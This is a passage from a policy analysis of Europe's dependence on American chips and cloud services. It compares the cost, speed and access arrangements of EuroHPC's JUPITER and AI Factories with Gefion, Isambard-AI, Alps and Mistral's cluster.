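Some defenders of Europe's position say it does not need to make everything, because its suppliers need Europe too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Without these machines and their maintenance, TSMC could not keep expanding production for Nvidia and AMD. RAND recommended this kind of indispensability.

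Europe has leverage, but it is hard to use. ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Washington has already pressed the Dutch government to limit sales to China. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licences, and it would be risking the country's most valuable company on behalf of the other 26 members. An embargo would also hit Taiwan first and eventually reduce the supply of accelerators to Europe. The pressure would build slowly because machines already in the factories would keep working for a while, whereas a cloud company can close an account in a day.

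Europe also has leverage as a customer. The Commission expects the European cloud market to exceed €200 billion a year by 2028. If the hyperscalers kept their 70%, they would have about €140 billion of annual sales to lose, and good reason to lobby against any American order that made European customers leave. The threat of customers leaving becomes more credible as European alternatives improve, which is a reason to support those alternatives even if most customers never switch.

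Mutual dependence should therefore deter a general ban on selling chips or cloud services to Europe, since both sides would suffer badly. It offers much less protection against a narrow measure, because no European government is likely to stop shipping lithography machines over one prosecutor's lost account. He needed another provider, outside the reach of American sanctions, that could take over his work the same day.

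## What Europe's public supercomputers have delivered

A publicly owned supercomputer can usually keep serving a user whom an American cloud company has to drop, but this helps only if public bodies can build such machines before their chips are outdated and allocate computing time sensibly. EuroHPC, which has the longest record, had bought twelve supercomputers and given computing time to 2,334 projects by December 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). Denmark, Britain and Switzerland have each tried a different arrangement.

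### How EuroHPC buys and shares a machine

EuroHPC asks participating states to propose a host, normally a research centre with the building, power and staff to run the machine. Once EuroHPC and the host have signed a hosting agreement, EuroHPC looks for a supplier. For its largest machines it uses a "competitive dialogue", in which officials, the host and rival vendors work out the specification together before the vendors make their final offers. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) credits this process with better prices and technology than a simple tender would have produced, though this is hard to check because no simple tender was run for comparison. EuroHPC also gives bidders credit for European technology and a secure supply chain. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, took EuroHPC to court over a purchase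 and lost in 2022.

The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and up to 35% for mid-range ones. The host country pays the rest, sometimes with its neighbours. EuroHPC owns the largest machines and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the host. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, and national bodies allocate the rest.

Applicants for the EU's share choose a route based on the size of their project, from short benchmark tests to the largest simulations, as IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* explains. Experts judge the larger applications on scientific excellence, impact and quality, and applicants typically wait months for an answer. The AI Factories have a quicker route for start-ups and small companies, and EuroHPC promises them free access within days. A fast-track award of 50,000 GPU-hours would run 64 chips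 for about a month. The same time would cost €125,000 at €2.50 per GPU-hour.

### JUPITER

In June 2022, EuroHPC chose the research centre at Jülich in western Germany to host JUPITER. It signed the purchase contract in October 2023. The machine opened in September 2025 and reached full capacity that November, 41 months after EuroHPC chose the site. Buying it and running it for several years costs about €500 million. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each.

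The public got about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators for that money. If users keep them busy 80% of the time for five years, each accelerator-hour will cost about €0.60, less than a third of the €1.93 a public owner would pay on the illustrative cluster. The €500 million may leave out some site and staff costs, but JUPITER would be much cheaper than renting even at twice the price. EuroHPC probably got a good deal because it ordered an unusually large batch of a chip that had just come out.

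The delay reduced that advantage. If rents for a given chip fall by 20% a year, JUPITER's chips lost more than a third of their rental value between the contract and full capacity, a loss that a private borrower could hardly survive.

JUPITER has also done less for European chipmaking than the Commission hoped. In April 2025 the Commission's evaluation called the Rhea processor, from the French company SiPearl, an "outstanding result" that would power part of the machine. Rhea was late, and JUPITER opened without it. Even with Rhea, Nvidia accelerators would have done the AI work.

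The best-known result so far is a simulation of the whole Earth at a resolution of about one kilometre, which tracked water, energy and carbon through the air, land and sea. No commercial tenant would have paid for this work, which won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a leading award in supercomputing.

Smaller machines can take even longer. Ducznal's *EuroHPC Infrastructure* lists 14 EuroHPC supercomputers, two more than EuroHPC had bought by the end of 2025. The two it had not bought are probably CASPIr in Ireland and Levente in Hungary, which it selected in the same round as JUPITER.

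### The 19 AI Factories

EuroHPC set up the AI Factories quickly. The Council changed EuroHPC's rules in June 2024 to allow them. EuroHPC opened the call for hosts in September and chose the first seven in December. It has since raised the number to 19 and added 13 "antennas", national centres that give local users remote access to a factory's machine.

Not all of the 19 AI factories get a new supercomputer, so their number is a better guide to how many support offices Europe has than to how many chips. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that Germany's factory uses JUPITER, while those in France and Greece will use Alice Recoque and Daedalus, which EuroHPC was already planning. Spain's factory is upgrading an existing machine, MareNostrum 5.

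Ordering the new machines has been slower. Stanciuc reports that the August 2026 contract for LUMI-AI was only the sixth for an AI Factory. The order came 20 months after LUMI-AI's host was chosen as one of the first seven in December 2024. The machine will not arrive until the second half of 2027, so a start-up waiting for the new chips since the 2024 announcement would wait about three years in total.

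### Who has used the time

By December 2025 EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours. A node is one computer in a cluster, often with four accelerators but in many cases none. Even if every node had four, the total would be 580 million accelerator-hours, about four years of sales for the illustrative cluster. Projects do not always use all the hours they are awarded.

EuroHPC JU awarded very little of its early computing time through calls meant for AI. This table shows what it had awarded through its three main calls by about November 2024.

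| Call | Projects | Node-hours | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and data-intensive | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

Some AI projects got time through the other two calls, and the AI Factories later opened their own access routes. Even so, the 1% share is a fair sign that EuroHPC bought the machines mainly for scientific simulation.

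It is harder to say how much companies use the supercomputers. IT4Innovations reports in *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* that one corporate user, Valeria Ospina-Bohorquez of the German fusion company Focused Energy, was named best EuroHPC user in 2025. Small and medium-sized companies made up 14.3% of participants in EuroHPC's research grants under the previous EU research programme and 10.2% under the current one, according to the Commission's evaluation. Their share of the money rose slightly, from 7.0% to 7.7%. Grants are a poor guide to machine time, though, because a company can use a supercomputer without winning one.

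EuroHPC and the Commission also ran a competition that gave four start-ups €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. At current rental prices for A100s of similar age, those hours would be worth roughly $8–13 million, far more than the cash. One winner, the Latvian language company Tilde, trained a 30-billion-parameter model focused on smaller European languages. A group of universities and companies used MareNostrum 5 to train EuroLLM, which covers all 24 official EU languages. These two models, like Mistral 7B, Alia and OLMo, are respectable and many people can use them freely, but none was close to the best of its time.

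Demand for free computing time is high. GENCI, which runs France's national supercomputing programme, handled 2,117 applications in 2024 for a total of 140 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 16,000 chips running for a year. But as with the free hours at the gigafactories, these requests are weak evidence of what users would pay.

EuroHPC helped Europe multiply its supercomputing power sixteenfold, but Europe only roughly kept its place in the world. The EU's share of the power of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers rose from 12% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2024. The Commission is proud of this increase, but most of it occurred because China almost stopped reporting its machines. Without China, the Commission's figures imply that the EU's share rose from about 20% to 22%. Over the same period, American supercomputing power grew from 2.4 to 2.7 times the EU's. The ranking also leaves out most private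 AI clusters, where the American lead is much larger.

### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, approved EuroHPC's 2024 accounts and found its payments legal, but criticised what the spending had failed to achieve.

EuroHPC had no new budget for the first AI Factories, so it cancelled or postponed other planned investments to award the seven hosts about €765 million. Spending commitments for digital infrastructure reached 22% of the year's budget, compared with 89% the year before. Meanwhile, EuroHPC's cash surplus grew from €841 million to €905 million, more than three times the price of the JUPITER contract.

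The office is also understaffed. EuroHPC needed 54 staff to manage about €7 billion and should have filled all its new posts by the end of 2023. A year later it had only 40 staff, or one for every €175 million. This shortage probably helps explain the slow purchasing.

Governments had contributed only 5% of what they are supposed to provide under the current programmes, although the true shortfall is smaller because this figure omits money that states pay directly to suppliers. Companies had provided an even smaller share, €2.8 million of a target of €900 million. The auditors blame the rules, which allow companies that belong to EuroHPC to contribute to only one kind of research project and so make the target impossible to reach.

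EuroHPC has also taken on some credit risk by paying advances to a supplier that ran into financial trouble. It estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. The auditors do not name the supplier. A public buyer that pays in advance faces the same risk as the prepaid customers described earlier.

### Gefion in Denmark

Denmark's Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia H100 GPUs, belongs to a company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, put in about DKK 600 million, and the state's export and investment fund put in about DKK 100 million. They announced the machine in March 2024 and opened it that October.

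Gefion was quick to build because its owners bought a machine with a standard Nvidia design, put it in an existing commercial data centre and did not need several governments to agree. It is also only about a sixteenth of JUPITER's size.

The company decides who gets time and sells it to businesses, universities and public bodies. A researcher without a grant therefore has to find a way to pay, as at any private cluster. The state owns only a small share, so it cannot easily overrule the foundation. A rival drug company might also hesitate to run confidential work on a machine whose main owner controls Novo Nordisk.

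Nothing in Denmark has gone as badly wrong as in Edinburgh, but Gefion soon needed more money. Euronews' *More computing power, more jobs* (2026) reported that its backers announced another DKK 500 million (€67 million) in November 2026. That is over two thirds of the original sum, and it came only two years after the machine opened.

### Isambard-AI and Edinburgh

The British government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs. The government chose Bristol in September 2023, and the full machine opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. Bristol saved time by housing the machine in prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building, and started a small first phase in 2024 so that researchers could begin early. The national research funding agency allocates computing time under the government priorities described earlier.

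The Edinburgh project went much worse. In October 2023 the government announced that the city would host an £800 million exascale machine. A new government cancelled it in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. By then the university had spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the government that had cancelled the project promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

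The UK took 20 months to get from one announcement of the Edinburgh machine to another, for roughly the same sum. In that time Bristol went from choosing a supplier to opening its machine, because it had a signed contract and Edinburgh had only a promise. Private builders also announce unfunded projects, and Nscale's Loughton site fell through for other reasons, but a government can reverse a decision for purely political reasons.

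### Alps and Apertus

Switzerland's federal government pays for the Alps supercomputer through the budget of its technical universities. ETH Zurich's Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano runs it. Most researchers apply for time through scientific review. Partners such as the national weather service have their own sections of the machine, so a big AI project cannot take computing time from the daily forecast.

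The centre built Alps in stages over several years, which makes its price hard to compare with JUPITER's. In April 2021 it announced the main part, scheduled for 2023, but didn't open it until September 2024, with more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the machine arrived just as the universities wanted to train a large language model.

The language model Apertus, released in September 2025, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the model. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. At €2.50 per GPU-hour, that would have cost about €15 million, too much for a university to spend on one experiment.

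Apertus is probably the strongest evidence that a public supercomputer can produce a public model from start to finish, but it is much less capable than the leading commercial models. Its training took slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, a level that 36 models had passed by October 2025. Apertus gives a Swiss hospital a model it can inspect, but a bank that wants the most capable model will still buy it from an American company.

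### Slow buying, scattered sites and old chips

Critics say that public bodies buy too slowly for a market in which the price of renting a chip can halve in three years. The experience of JUPITER and the AI Factories supports this criticism. The Commission complains that joint funding with national governments brings "long delays", and reports that EuroHPC took an average of 250.7 days to award research grants. These grants are separate from machine purchases but depend on many of the same national budgets. For almost two years, it was unclear whether governments could use the EU's pandemic recovery fund to pay their share.

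But Bristol's supercomputer took 22 months with only public money. Joint funding seems to cause more of the delay than public ownership, and EuroHPC could shorten it by asking states to commit their share before it picks a host. A similar approach was used in the gigafactory call, which had to be extended, so EuroHPC would also have to turn some states away.

Politics also affects where the machines go. If the states match the EU's €765 million for the first seven AI Factories, the total will buy about 30,000 accelerators at the illustrative price of €50,000. Together on one site, these could train a very large model, but an equal split would give each of the seven sites about 4,400, enough for a model like Apertus but not for one much larger. Five other countries are helping to buy LUMI-AI for Finland, so some governments will pay for a machine abroad, although defenders of the split argue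 that they won't. Seven sites do suit the many users who need only a few dozen accelerators. EuroHPC is also spending €20 million on a platform to connect its machines, which should let users apply and log in through one system, but accelerators in Greece and Finland still won't be able to train one model together efficiently.

Old hardware is a bigger worry. LUMI and Leonardo opened in 2022 and were still among the world's ten most powerful scientific supercomputers in late 2025. They have aged well for climate science but less well for AI, where newer chips are many times faster. Saving €55 million a year for five years would buy another JUPITER at the 2023 contract price. The EU works in seven-year budgets and does not save up in this way, and the auditors' report shows that it instead moves money from older plans to new priorities. A five-year loan is harsh on a private borrower, but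 it does force the borrower to plan for the end of the hardware's useful life.

One worry about capture is that the same insiders always get the computing time. In the main calls up to 2024, 75 very large projects received 70% of the time, and the Commission found that most recipients of EuroHPC's research grants had also taken part in the previous programme. This isn't necessarily unfair, because simulating the whole Earth takes a great deal of time and few teams know how to do it. Reserving small awards for first-time applicants would help, and the AI Factories' quick access routes partly serve that purpose.

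The other worry is that companies will keep the profits from machines the public paid for. Kapoor compares AI with railways, telecommunications and energy, where public infrastructure also supported private fortunes. He cites an expected €10 billion of European investment in supercomputing and AI Factories between 2021 and 2027. Mistral, for example, got its start partly on Leonardo, though it released Mistral 7B for anyone to use. The four start-ups that won the competition also had to publish their results openly. Nvidia may benefit more than the companies that use the machines. According to the Commission's evaluation, it has 98% of the market for accelerators in scientific supercomputers, so it receives most of the money EuroHPC spends on chips, whoever uses them.

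### Public and private sites compared

| | JUPITER | Isambard-AI | Gefion | Alps | Mistral, near Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 24,000 | 5,448 | 1,528 | Over 10,000 | 13,800 |
| Months from announcement or choice of site to opening | 39 | 22 | 7 | 41 | About 15, as planned |
| Cost per accelerator | €21,000, with running costs | About €48,000 | About €61,000 | Not comparable | €51,000 of debt alone |
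| Who decides on access | EuroHPC and German science bodies | The British government and its research agency | The company that owns it | The Swiss centre and its partners | Mistral |

The month counts are only roughly comparable. Mistral's starts when it chose a site and JUPITER's when EuroHPC chose one, but Alps's starts with a public announcement, made when planning was well under way. Private companies also tend to announce a site after they have done much of the work. Mistral is one of the faster private builders, whereas Colosseum has taken far longer than its suppliers expected.

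Comparing cost per chip overstates the public machines' price advantage, because Mistral's chips are newer. If each one does about two and a half times the work of an H100, Mistral borrowed about €20,000 per H100 equivalent, almost the same as JUPITER's cost per chip. JUPITER's figure includes running costs and Mistral's leaves out the company's own money, so JUPITER was probably still cheaper. But Mistral ordered later and got better chips, which made up for most of EuroHPC's lower price per chip.

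Public and debt-financed private supercomputers differ most in who can get access to them. A Latvian language company could get 2 million GPU-hours from EuroHPC without a customer or a credit rating, which no indebted private owner could offer. A company that needs 5,000 chips next month and can pay for them could not get them through EuroHPC's calls and would do better with a neocloud, if one had any available.

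Use is the hardest thing to compare because neoclouds count the hours they sell, EuroHPC's headline figure is the hours it awards, and engineers measure how much of the chips' capacity is used. EuroHPC could ask every host to report accelerator-hours used, by type of user and waiting time, and require the gigafactories to report the same figures before it pays for their computing time.
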